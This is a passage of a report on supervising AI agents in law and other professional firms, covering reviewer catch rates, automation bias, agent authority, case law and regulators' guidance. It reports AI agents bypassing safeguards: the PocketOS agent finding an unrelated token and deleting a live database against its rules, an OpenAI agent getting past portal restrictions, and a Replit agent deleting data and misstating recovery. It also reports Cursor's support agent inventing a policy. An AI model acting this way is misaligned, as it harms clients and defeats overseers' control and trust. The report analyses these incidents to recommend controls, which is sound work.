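Adding a reviewer is the obvious response to a low catch rate. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, and an associate and then a partner review each draft. Each of them catches 80 per cent of errors when checking properly. If they check independently, the associate misses a fifth of the errors and the partner misses a fifth of those:

10% × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4%

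If the partner approves whatever the associate has passed, the firm pays for a second review that catches nothing more, and the residual error is 10% × 0.2 = 2%. The reverse happened in Cork v Smith, where the senior associate gave the letter only a cursory look because the partner had already approved it.

Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between. If the partner checks half the drafts properly and approves the rest without checking them, 1.2 per cent of drafts still have an error. If she checks every draft, but the errors the associate missed are also hard for her to spot and she catches only 40 per cent of them, the result is the same.

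Two reviewers can do worse than one. The associate may check less carefully because he knows the partner will review the draft, and the partner may do the same because she knows he has already checked it. If each catches only half of the errors that reach them, 2.5 per cent of drafts go out with an error, compared with 2 per cent with a single reviewer who knows nobody else will check.

It also matters whether the reviewers look at the same thing. Suppose that out of 100 drafts, six contain an error on the page, such as a false quotation, and four others omit something important. If both reviewers read only the draft, each can catch 80 per cent of the visible errors but none of the omissions, and about 4.2 bad drafts reach clients. If the associate reads the drafts while the partner compares the agent's logs with the clients' folders and catches 80 per cent of the omissions, the number falls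 to 2, even though each visible error gets one check instead of two.

A firm can keep reviews independent by asking each reviewer to record what they opened, and by hiding the associate's verdict from the partner until she has reached her own. This takes more of the partner's time, which is usually the firm's scarcest resource.

### How much checking a firm can afford

Software companies ran into this limit early, because AI increased the amount of code before anyone had more time to review it. Developers submit changes to shared code as "pull requests", which colleagues usually review before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output of pull requests within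 a year.

Within ten months, the average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

| | Before or early in the rollout | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
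| Pull requests that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate how much reviewing people did. Because the total had tripled, the 21 per cent reviewed with comments was about 1.7 times as many as before, or slightly more per reviewer. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved about twice as many as before without comment. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 per cent of the old total to 32 per cent of the new one.

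The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and so did the rate of follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that both measures miss many defects. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets and whose developers chose when to start using AI. Perhaps much of the lost human review had caught few problems, or the AI reviewers made up for its loss.

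This should give a law firm little comfort. Developers can undo a bad change the same afternoon, and automatic tests often reveal the problem. But if a firm gives a client the wrong notice period, the mistake may not be discovered until the supplier sues. By then, the firm could have given a hundred other clients the same kind of advice.

Other evidence from software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI code. Among the most heavily automated contributors, though,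 the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that when reviewers have more work than they can handle, they can become fatigued and do shallow reviews or skip them. It also describes a company, StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. Professional firms can't solve the problem that way, because their partners have to supervise the work they sign.

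A partner's checking time limits how much work the firm can safely produce. Suppose she has 15 hours a week for review, and properly checking a memo takes an hour. Three juniors together might draft 15 memos a week, which she would just have time to check. An agent could draft 60, which would leave her 15 minutes for each.

If 10 per cent of the agent's memos contain an error, a reviewer who checks 15 memos a week and catches 80 per cent of the bad ones will miss about one every three weeks. If she checks 60 a week and her catch rate falls to 40 per cent, she will miss between three and four every week, which is 12 times as many from only four times as many memos.

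The firm still benefits at 15 memos, because it no longer pays for the drafting. To produce more memos safely, it has to find more reviewers or shorten the check without catching fewer errors. If the agent supplies the notice clauses in full and links each claim to its source, a proper check might take half an hour, and the limit would double to 30. Tomašev and colleagues say it is an open question how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue. A firm could find its own limit by timing proper reviews before it sets output targets.

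### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

A reviewer with enough time may still review poorly, partly because of automation bias, the over-trust that Singapore's framework also covers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

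Given the finding about effort, a firm encourages approval if approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it means writing an explanation and waiting for a new version. The firm could ask for a short note with either decision, such as which clauses the partner read, so that approving a draft takes about as much effort as rejecting it.

It is less clear how strongly automation bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. These participants earned more by working fast and had no stake in the outcome. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias in such experts had much weaker evidence. The experiment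 by Wiles and colleagues fits this pattern. Managers reviewing familiar documents were no less accurate on average when they thought AI had written them, but they still missed most of the errors. Professionals may therefore be less prone to automation bias than online workers but still poor at catching errors.

A reviewer can also rationally decide not to check. Suppose a check takes £200 of a partner's time and catches 80 per cent of errors, and each missed error costs the firm £5,000. If 10 per cent of the agent's memos contain an error, each check prevents an average loss of £400 and is worth doing. If a better agent makes errors in only 4 per cent of memos, each check prevents an average loss of £160, and a partner who considers only cost will stop checking.

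The share of memos reaching clients with an error has risen from 2 per cent with the old agent and the check to 4 per cent with the better agent and no check. The firm's expected cost has fallen from £300 to £200 a memo, not counting the cost of running the agent, so its accounts will show an improvement while twice as many clients get bad advice. Dell'Acqua formally models a related problem in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. As an AI system becomes more accurate, the people working with it have less reason to make an effort, and the combined result can be worse than with a weaker system.

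### Tools that help the reviewer

Linking each statement in a draft to its source should make checking quicker, but there is little evidence so far that it makes people check better. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 researchers worked with AI-written answers to questions about scientific papers. One version of the interface gave ordinary citations, and the other split the answer into claims and matched each with evidence from the papers. The researchers trusted the answers less with the detailed version, but they edited the text in much the same way with both. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from using the evidence properly.

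A smaller study, *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), tested BLIP, a tool that finds the passages that support an AI answer. Eight people checked answers about four documents, including a legal and a financial one. When they had no supporting passages, or poor ones, they often went back to searching the document for keywords. They rated how useful the passages were, but those ratings don't show whether the tool helped them catch more errors. Keyword search can miss errors. A partner who searches for "30 days" will find the original clause, which seems to confirm the memo, and may never reach the amendment.

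Links to sources also don't help reviewers find omissions, because there is no statement to link. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) takes a more promising approach for depositions, which are witnesses' sworn testimony before trial. It aims to show the lawyer what a summary has left out, as well as which of its claims lack support. This is possible because the transcript is a single finite text, and a firm could treat a client's folder the same way.

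A second model can also check the first model's work. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors in 1,300 short excerpts from legal briefs and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4 per cent of the errors. That is about twice the catch rate of the managers in the other experiment, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Its F1 score was only 55.0 per cent. If both figures describe the same flags, its precision was about 41 per cent, or about six false alarms for every four real errors it flagged. All the models struggled with the subtler errors. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

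A lawyer can open a flagged citation in a minute or two, so false alarms matter less than the risk that she opens only the flagged ones. No human then reviews the unflagged citations, and the errors among them are likely to be the subtle ones that the checker is bad at finding. A partner who relies on her associate has the same problem. The checker works best as an addition to the lawyer's own review, or as a filter that catches the obvious errors before she starts.

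*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding an AI system's less certain predictions from hospital clinicians. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more problems (false negatives), possibly because they treated the absence of a warning as an all-clear. A partner could easily do the same with a memo that marks only some of its statements as doubtful.

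### Reviewers who never did the work

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether people who never did junior work can review it. The closest evidence is about learning.

The abstract on Wiles's *WORKS IN PROGRESS* page describes a randomised trial in which consultants at the consulting firm BCG used ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their own skills. They scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher than the control group on the three tasks, and came close to BCG's own data scientists on two of them. But they learned little from the work, and afterwards, without ChatGPT, they answered technical questions no better than the control group.

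The trial was short and tested what the consultants knew, not whether they could spot mistakes in someone else's analysis. But the two are surely related, because someone who can't explain why a statistical method suits a problem is unlikely to notice when an agent has chosen the wrong one. A trainee who produces good memos through an agent for three years could look ready to supervise even though the work taught her little.

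Some firms may already be giving these skills less weight. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study in *Management Science*, found that firms quickly placed less emphasis on some skills after generative AI arrived, and that the effect grew after GPT-4's release. The study raises the possibility that firms could lose human expertise in the areas they automate, but doesn't claim that this has happened. Emphasis on task allocation and conflict resolution was more stable, which suggests that firms still rely on people for judgement.

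A modest loss of reviewing skill could have a large effect on how many errors reach clients. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and verify the result. In this model, arbitrarily small differences in the ability to verify can lead to sharply different behaviour, even if nobody is biased towards AI. Suppose, as before, that a check costs £200, the agent makes errors in 4 per cent of memos and each error costs £7,000. A partner who catches 80 per cent of errors prevents an average loss of £224 by checking a memo, so she checks, and 0.8 per cent of memos go out with an error. Her successor catches 70 per cent. His check would prevent an average loss of only £196, so he doesn't check, and 4 per cent of memos go out with an error, five times her rate.

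This model describes people who weigh only costs, and a professional has other reasons to check. It still suggests that a firm should make the check compulsory rather than let each partner decide whether it is worthwhile.

Some checks don't require experience of the work. Anyone could have compared Deloitte Australia's footnotes with its list of sources, and a new trainee can compare an agent's log with a client's folder. Experience matters more for noticing that an argument is missing or a clause is unusual for this kind of contract. Even there, it is no guarantee, since the experienced managers missed more than half of the planted errors in documents they knew well.

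A firm could test its own reviewers by planting known errors, including omissions, in old memos and giving the memos both to partners who trained before AI and to newer staff who have mostly supervised agents. If the newer staff catch fewer errors, the firm will find out while it still has people who can teach them.

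## Agents that speak or act for a firm without prior review

Even a reviewer who misses most errors catches some, but some agents answer clients or change clients' records before anyone at the firm has checked their work. The client may then be the first person to notice a mistake, and the firm has to rely on the limits it set for the agent beforehand and on how quickly it can undo the damage.

### Three kinds of authority

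An agent's authority depends on what the firm permits, which can be understood in several ways. Suppose the law firm in the supply-contract example gives an agent a mailbox to confirm receipt of documents and arrange calls. The manufacturer writes to that address to ask whether it can end the contract on day 31, and the agent says yes.

Nobody at the firm meant the agent to give legal advice, so the reply exceeded its intended authority. It was still within the agent's technical permission, because the mailbox will send any text to any address. The agent also had what lawyers call apparent authority, because the manufacturer had asked its lawyers a question, got an answer from their address, and could reasonably assume that the firm stood behind it.

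| Kind of authority | What sets it | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended | The firm's instructions and policies | Confirm receipt and arrange calls |
| Technical | Logins, access tokens and software settings | Send anything to anyone from the firm's address |
| Apparent | What the firm says and does in front of the client | Answer questions about the client's contract |

Apparent authority comes from the law on human agents. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) quotes the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which an outsider must reasonably believe that the agent may act for the principal (the person or firm it represents), and that belief must come from something the principal said or did. An instruction to the agent therefore doesn't protect the firm if the client never saw it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same idea to customer-service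 chatbots, and treats the scripts and protocols a business gives its chatbot as the chatbot's actual authority.

Courts have not settled how far this law covers software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends it as a guide to who is liable when an AI agent exceeds its authority, but warns against treating AI systems like people. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, expects English courts to ask, among other things, whether the outsider reasonably believed that the agent had authority. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, has warned its member firms about agents that act beyond what their users intended.

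### Moffatt v Air Canada

The best-known decision on a company's unreviewed chatbot did not address the question of authority. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to another page of the website, where Air Canada ruled out applications after travel.

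Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the lower fare within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and gave its reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

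Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

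Rivers decided the claim as negligent misrepresentation, or carelessly giving someone wrong information that causes them a loss. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling them a service, and it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and would not otherwise have flown at short notice for the full fare. Rivers found this reasonable because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms in its defence but never produced them.

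He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. He seems to have made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.

Under this reasoning, Moffatt only had to show that the airline had carelessly given out wrong information, not that the chatbot had authority to promise a refund. A law firm whose agent gives a client the wrong notice period would have trouble arguing that its case is different, since the client is paying for accurate information.

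The decision carries limited weight, though. The tribunal hears only claims of up to C$5,000, as the Canadian law firm Lerners LLP notes, and Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. A company that could show careful testing or a clear contract term might do better.

Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a Chinese case with different facts and a different result. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, then "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The user sued the developer, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. It held that an AI system is not a legal subject, cannot act as anyone's representative and so cannot bind its provider with a promise. Rivers also refused to treat the chatbot as a separate entity, but in his case that left the airline responsible.

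The two decisions can be reconciled by their facts. The Chinese user wanted to enforce a promise made by a general-purpose app while answering a question about someone else's campus, and no sensible person would expect the developer to have made that promise. Moffatt wanted compensation for a plausible statement by Air Canada's chatbot about the airline's own refunds. A professional firm's agent answering a client about the client's own affairs is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot than to the Chinese app.

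### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Some wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that this was expected behaviour. The email, as quoted by eWeek, called one device per subscription "a core security feature", but no such policy existed.

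The story spread among programmers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy and that customers could use several machines. He apologised for the confusion and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

The agent only answered email, as it was meant to, but even this narrow technical permission let it tell paying customers that their subscription terms had changed. The human name made this worse, because customers who believe a member of staff has looked into a problem have less reason to question the answer. A law firm that signs an agent's emails with a person's name would increase the agent's apparent authority in the same way.

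### How often service agents get it right

There are few reliable public figures on how often AI customer-service agents resolve cases correctly or how often companies withdraw the agents. Amiram Shachar, who runs a security company, told Goldman that the payments company Klarna had reversed its plan to replace all its human service agents after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations. His account is secondhand, and it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

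Vendors seem to expect that agents will often need help. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building handovers to people into their service products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. This pricing gives a vendor a reason to improve its agent, but it may also give the vendor a reason to make handovers harder.

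Firms should be careful with a "resolution rate" that counts every conversation closed without a person, because it includes conversations that ended with a wrong answer. Moffatt's chat with Air Canada would count as a success, because Moffatt got a clear answer and acted on it. Suppose a firm's agent gets 1,000 client questions a month and closes 700 without help, 35 of them with a wrong answer. The firm then discourages handovers to staff, and the agent closes another 100, 20 of them with a wrong answer because these questions are harder. The resolution rate rises from 70 to 80 per cent, while the number of wrong answers rises from 35 to 55.

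To measure correctness, someone has to check a random sample of closed conversations against the right answers. It also helps to count what happens afterwards, and in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware suggests watching for signs such as a rise in suppliers' queries. For a law firm, an equivalent sign would be clients ringing to ask about something the agent has already answered.

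### Deleted data at Replit and PocketOS

Wrong answers leave the client some chance to notice before acting on them. When an agent acts directly on live data, that chance disappears.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to live data during development.

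Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV (2025). Replit also separated test data from live data, improved its rollback system and began developing a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database, while the published app uses a different one.

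In April 2026 a similar failure reached a company's paying clients. PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) summarises the account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X. An agent, Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login didn't match. It searched for another way in and found an access token in an unrelated file. The token was created for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed deletion of stored data. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds.

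The next morning customers arrived at rental lots that had no record of their bookings. Staff rebuilt reservations from payment logs, calendars and emails. Crane believed that three months of data and the recent backups were gone, and Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reported them as lost. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the backups had only looked unavailable.

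Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway, whose system hadn't asked for confirmation. Abdelwahab pointed out that the token gave access to the whole account although narrower ones were available, but he conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice clear. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, and after the incident it extended this to deletions made by software.

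PocketOS's written rules forbade the agent from deleting anything without permission, so its intended authority was narrow, but its technical permission covered every project in the account. Apparent authority was not involved, because the rental companies had never dealt with the agent. A law firm could have the same problem if it gave an agent a login for renaming documents that also let it delete a client's folder.

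A firm also needs to tell those affected quickly. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past restrictions on an Australian government health-statistics portal and opened non-public files. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said the delay after discovery was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A firm that reports a mistake to a client's general inbox could lose time in the same way.

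### Controls that work without a reviewer

Written rules did not stop the agent at PocketOS, so a firm needs limits that the agent cannot ignore. The most basic is to give it only the access its task requires. Keeping the agent away from live data would have prevented the loss at Replit, and a token that could only change domains would have prevented the one at PocketOS. The firm also has to limit what an agent can do within the projects it can reach, because a token limited to one project might still have let the PocketOS agent delete that project's data.

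Sending and spending limits cap the harm from a fault nobody has noticed yet. If an agent sends 200 client emails a day, 2 per cent of them contain a harmful mistake, and the firm takes five days to find out, 20 clients will have received one. A limit of 50 emails a day would reduce that number to five. A spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment, since an agent that may refund £200 at a time can give away £20,000 in 100 refunds. Neither limit would have fully prevented any of these incidents, although a sending limit might have reduced the number of Cursor customers who heard about the invented policy.

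Before an irreversible act, the system should wait for a person's approval, which must come through a channel the agent can't use. Crane complained that Railway did not make the agent type "DELETE" to confirm, but an agent can easily type a word. In an example from ITPro's article, an agent that handles invoices can settle small differences itself, but a change to a supplier's bank details might need a check outside its control.

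People can also approve things without thinking. Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro that if people approve 99 per cent of an agent's proposals, the firm probably has "a rubber stamp". The warning is useful, but the approval rate is a poor test of reviewers because it also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If an agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of its work. If it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, reviewers who catch only 41 per cent of the errors, like the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, will approve about 96 per cent. A firm could test its reviewers better by planting a few bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many they catch.

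When approval would take too long, a delay can replace it, provided someone checks the pending actions before they take effect. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion. A law firm could hold an agent's emails for an hour before they go out, which causes little trouble when the client isn't waiting.

Escalation, or passing a case to a person, is the main defence against wrong answers. Cursor's agent could have referred to staff any question that the company's published policies didn't answer, and Air Canada could have sent questions about refunds to its staff. The firm can't rely on customers to ask for a person, because a customer who has been given a plausible wrong answer has no reason to. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by telephone the same day about the size of the discount, but there is no evidence that the 90-day rule came up.

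California will set a time limit on handovers from 1 January 2027, PYMNTS reports. A business with revenue above $500 million will have a quarter of an hour to put the customer through to a human or arrange a return call, and each breach could cost it as much as $5,000. This should help people stuck in a loop with a chatbot, but it probably would not have helped Moffatt.

Agents also need to stop and alert a person when something blocks them. The PocketOS agent should have stopped when the login didn't match, and the one on the Australian portal when the site refused it access. Software outside the agent can enforce the stop, for example by suspending the agent's access after a set number of refusals.

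Finally, an agent should have its own login and a log that it can't edit. Otherwise the firm may be unable to tell the agent's actions from a person's, or to shut the agent out without locking out staff. Diomidis Spinellis's essay *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* recalls the collapse of Barings Bank in 1995. Nick Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that recorded it, which let him hide his losses. An agent that can edit its own log similarly controls both its actions and the record of them. But a log is little use if nobody reads it. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a retrospective review almost two months after it happened.

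| Control | Would probably have prevented | Might have reduced the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow permissions | Replit, PocketOS | Australian portal, if the agent could reach only approved sites |
| Sending and spending limits | None | Cursor |
| Approval or delay before irreversible acts | Replit, PocketOS | None |
| Escalation to a person | Air Canada, Cursor, PocketOS, Australian portal | None |
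| Separate credentials with a log | PocketOS, if the agent could use no others | Cursor, by showing who got the wrong answer; Australian portal, by earlier discovery |

Escalation is less reliable than it looks in the table, because it works only if the agent or the software around it recognises when to escalate. Cursor's agent might have treated its invented policy as a published one and so not escalated. Permissions don't depend on that judgement, but they can't ensure that an answer is true. A firm that can't make escalation reliable should have the agent draft replies to questions about a client's rights or money, and have a person send them.

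Each agent also needs a named owner who can switch it off. The owner should test this before an emergency and time how long the agent takes to stop sending messages.

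## Professional duties of those who supervise the work

The owner of an AI agent may have to answer to a professional regulator for what the agent has done, even after switching it off. Law, accounting and finance already had rules about supervising other people's work, and regulators have mostly applied those rules to AI instead of writing new ones. The existing rules make it fairly clear who is responsible, but leave firms unsure how much checking is enough.

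### Relying on someone else's work

Solicitors in England and Wales follow the SRA's code of conduct. Under rule 3.5, a solicitor who supervises others stays accountable for their work and must supervise it effectively. Rule 3.6 requires her to make sure the people she manages are competent and keep their knowledge up to date. Firms have similar duties under a separate code, and their managers share responsibility for meeting them.

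A solicitor can meet one half of rule 3.5 and fail the other. Suppose the partner in the supply-contract example checks the memo carefully and still misses the amendment. She is accountable for the memo, but she may well have supervised it effectively. If she signs it unread, she has failed to supervise even if the advice is right. In its guidance for firms, *Effective supervision*, the SRA accepts that negligent work doesn't always prove a failure of supervision. It also warns that it may take action over a serious failure of supervision that has not directly harmed a client.

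The main English decision on relying on AI research is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). QLS Proctor's *Your obligations when AI is used by others* (2025) summarises the two cases the court heard together. In Ayinde, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training) drafted a document containing invented material, and the solicitors on the case did not investigate when someone raised the problem. In Al-Haroun, the solicitor relied on research the client had done with AI.

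The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even when someone else did the research. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Senior judges fire warning over misuse of AI before courts*, these sources include the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. Edge (2025) quotes the judges comparing this duty to that of a lawyer who uses the work of a trainee or pupil, or something found through an internet search.

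The duty in Ayinde comes from relying on work, whoever or whatever produced it. It applies when a lawyer relies on a trainee, whom the lawyer supervises, but also when a lawyer relies on a search engine, which nobody supervises. It also applied to Al-Haroun's solicitor, who did not supervise his client. The duty therefore applies to an agent's work whether or not an agent is like a trainee. But it only covers checking the result, and a firm also has to decide what to let an agent do and when to stop it.

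The judges also called, though only in general terms, for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from people with leadership responsibilities in the profession, according to the Bar Council's *AI in law*. These measures had to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and follows their duties when using AI. Burges Salmon's *Professional conduct and AI* reports that the court also sent the judgment to the regulators and asked them to consider urgently what more to do.

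### What a solicitor may delegate

English law reserves some legal work to authorised people, such as solicitors. This includes the "conduct of litigation", which covers formal steps such as starting a claim. On 16 September 2025, while the regulators were considering their response to Ayinde, the High Court held in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* that unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation, even under supervision. This meant that everyday delegation in law firms might be a crime, and Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm the ruling caused.

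The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026). An unauthorised person may do any of the tasks involved in conducting litigation on behalf of an authorised person, as long as the authorised person retains responsibility for them. Crowther, Williams and Brain (2026), in *Mazur decision*, quote the key passage, which treats the authorised person as the one conducting the litigation. The person conducting the litigation is therefore the one who directs the work and answers for it, even if someone else types the document.

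This seems to help firms that want to use agents. If a paralegal can prepare and file a claim for a solicitor, an agent arguably can too, provided the solicitor stays in control. An article in the Law Gazette applies Mazur to AI in this way, arguing that the law lets lawyers delegate work but they must keep control of it. It also points out that any one lawyer will find it harder to keep continuous control as the work becomes faster and more fragmented.

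The supervisor's control has to be real. Lady Justice Andrews, one of the three appeal judges, cautioned that it is still an offence if an unauthorised person is really running the litigation on their own account (LexisNexis, 2026). The SRA's guidance lists signs of this, such as that person deciding strategy or dealing with the court as if they were responsible for the case.

An agent could show the same signs. Suppose the supplier sues the manufacturer, and the law firm's agent drafts the defence, chooses which allegations to admit and files the document overnight. If a paralegal did this alone, the SRA could take action against both the paralegal and the solicitor, but it could not take action against an agent, which has no legal personality. The Court of Appeal's decision in Mazur concerned people, so it does not settle who is conducting the litigation when a solicitor has lost control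 of software. The safest assumption for a solicitor is that she will be treated as conducting it.

Mazur affects less of a junior's work than the alarm about it suggested. The conduct of litigation still has no settled definition, as LexisNexis notes, but the courts have interpreted it narrowly. According to the SRA's summary of the cases, it probably doesn't include giving legal advice, gathering evidence or writing to the other side. The agent's memo on ending the supply contract falls outside it, as would a termination letter. Rule 3.5 covers all of this work, whether or not it is a reserved legal activity.

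### What the legal regulators say about AI

The SRA (2026) published its revised supervision guidance on 12 June. The document grew from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, but only two paragraphs are about AI. In them, the SRA asks firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like in practice, to give the output "appropriate human review", and to keep an authorised individual ultimately responsible. It doesn't say whether a person has to look at every output.

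In *Misuse of AI*, a warning notice issued on 17 August 2026, the SRA warns that supervisors of junior staff may be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. Anyone who fails to take proper account of the notice risks disciplinary action. The Law Gazette reports that the SRA had received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and was investigating inaccurate citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. The reports are not findings, and they don't show how common such problems are.

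Under the notice, a solicitor should also be sure that every case cited in a court document is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and supports the argument. For court documents, this answers the question the June guidance left open. Checking a sample is not enough, and neither is a quick search to see whether each case exists. *Beyond Ayinde*, in Solicitors Journal, criticises such a search because it tests the citation and not what the case decided.

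The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, is warier of agents. Its *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technologies* (2026) took effect on 18 May and tells barristers to treat agentic features, which let an AI system act automatically on its own output, "with absolute caution". The BSB considers these features high-risk for most work at the Bar. It makes an exception for simple administration, such as automatic reminders to clients about appointments or missing documents, but says barristers should keep strict controls on it.

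The BSB assesses risk in three parts: what the work is for, how the barrister uses the tool, and the tool itself. An agent that sends meeting reminders has a low-risk purpose but is a high-risk tool. The BSB sensibly asks barristers to consider how the three parts interact, but leaves them to work out the answer. For sending reminders, an agent that can write only to the client's confirmed address is much safer than one with access to the whole mailbox.

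In the warning notice, the SRA treats what AI produces as the solicitor's own work, whereas the BSB treats using AI as outsourcing. A barrister therefore has to check the provider's contract as well as the output, and make sure the provider will keep clients' information confidential. The BSB thinks free public AI tools are unlikely to meet its conditions. Barristers should also keep suitable records, which may include logs and prompts.

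Treating the use of AI agents as outsourcing is useful because it directs attention to what happens before the agent starts work. A barrister who checks only the finished opinion could still have given a client's confidential information to the wrong company. But in ordinary outsourcing, the other business can answer questions and may have professional duties of its own. An AI provider can explain its product in general terms, but it probably can't explain why the agent ignored a particular amendment.

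### American lawyers, auditors and financial firms

Each American state disciplines its own lawyers, usually under rules based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 5.1 covers supervising other lawyers, and Rule 5.3 covers help from people who are not lawyers. Both require supervisors to make reasonable efforts to ensure the work meets professional standards. A supervisor is responsible for someone else's misconduct only if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or found out in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

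For an agent's mistakes, this differs little from the English rule, though it sounds more lenient. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer who signs a brief has her own duties of competence and honesty to the court. If an agent invented a case in that brief, the disciplinary authority could examine the lawyer's own conduct without deciding whether the agent had committed misconduct.

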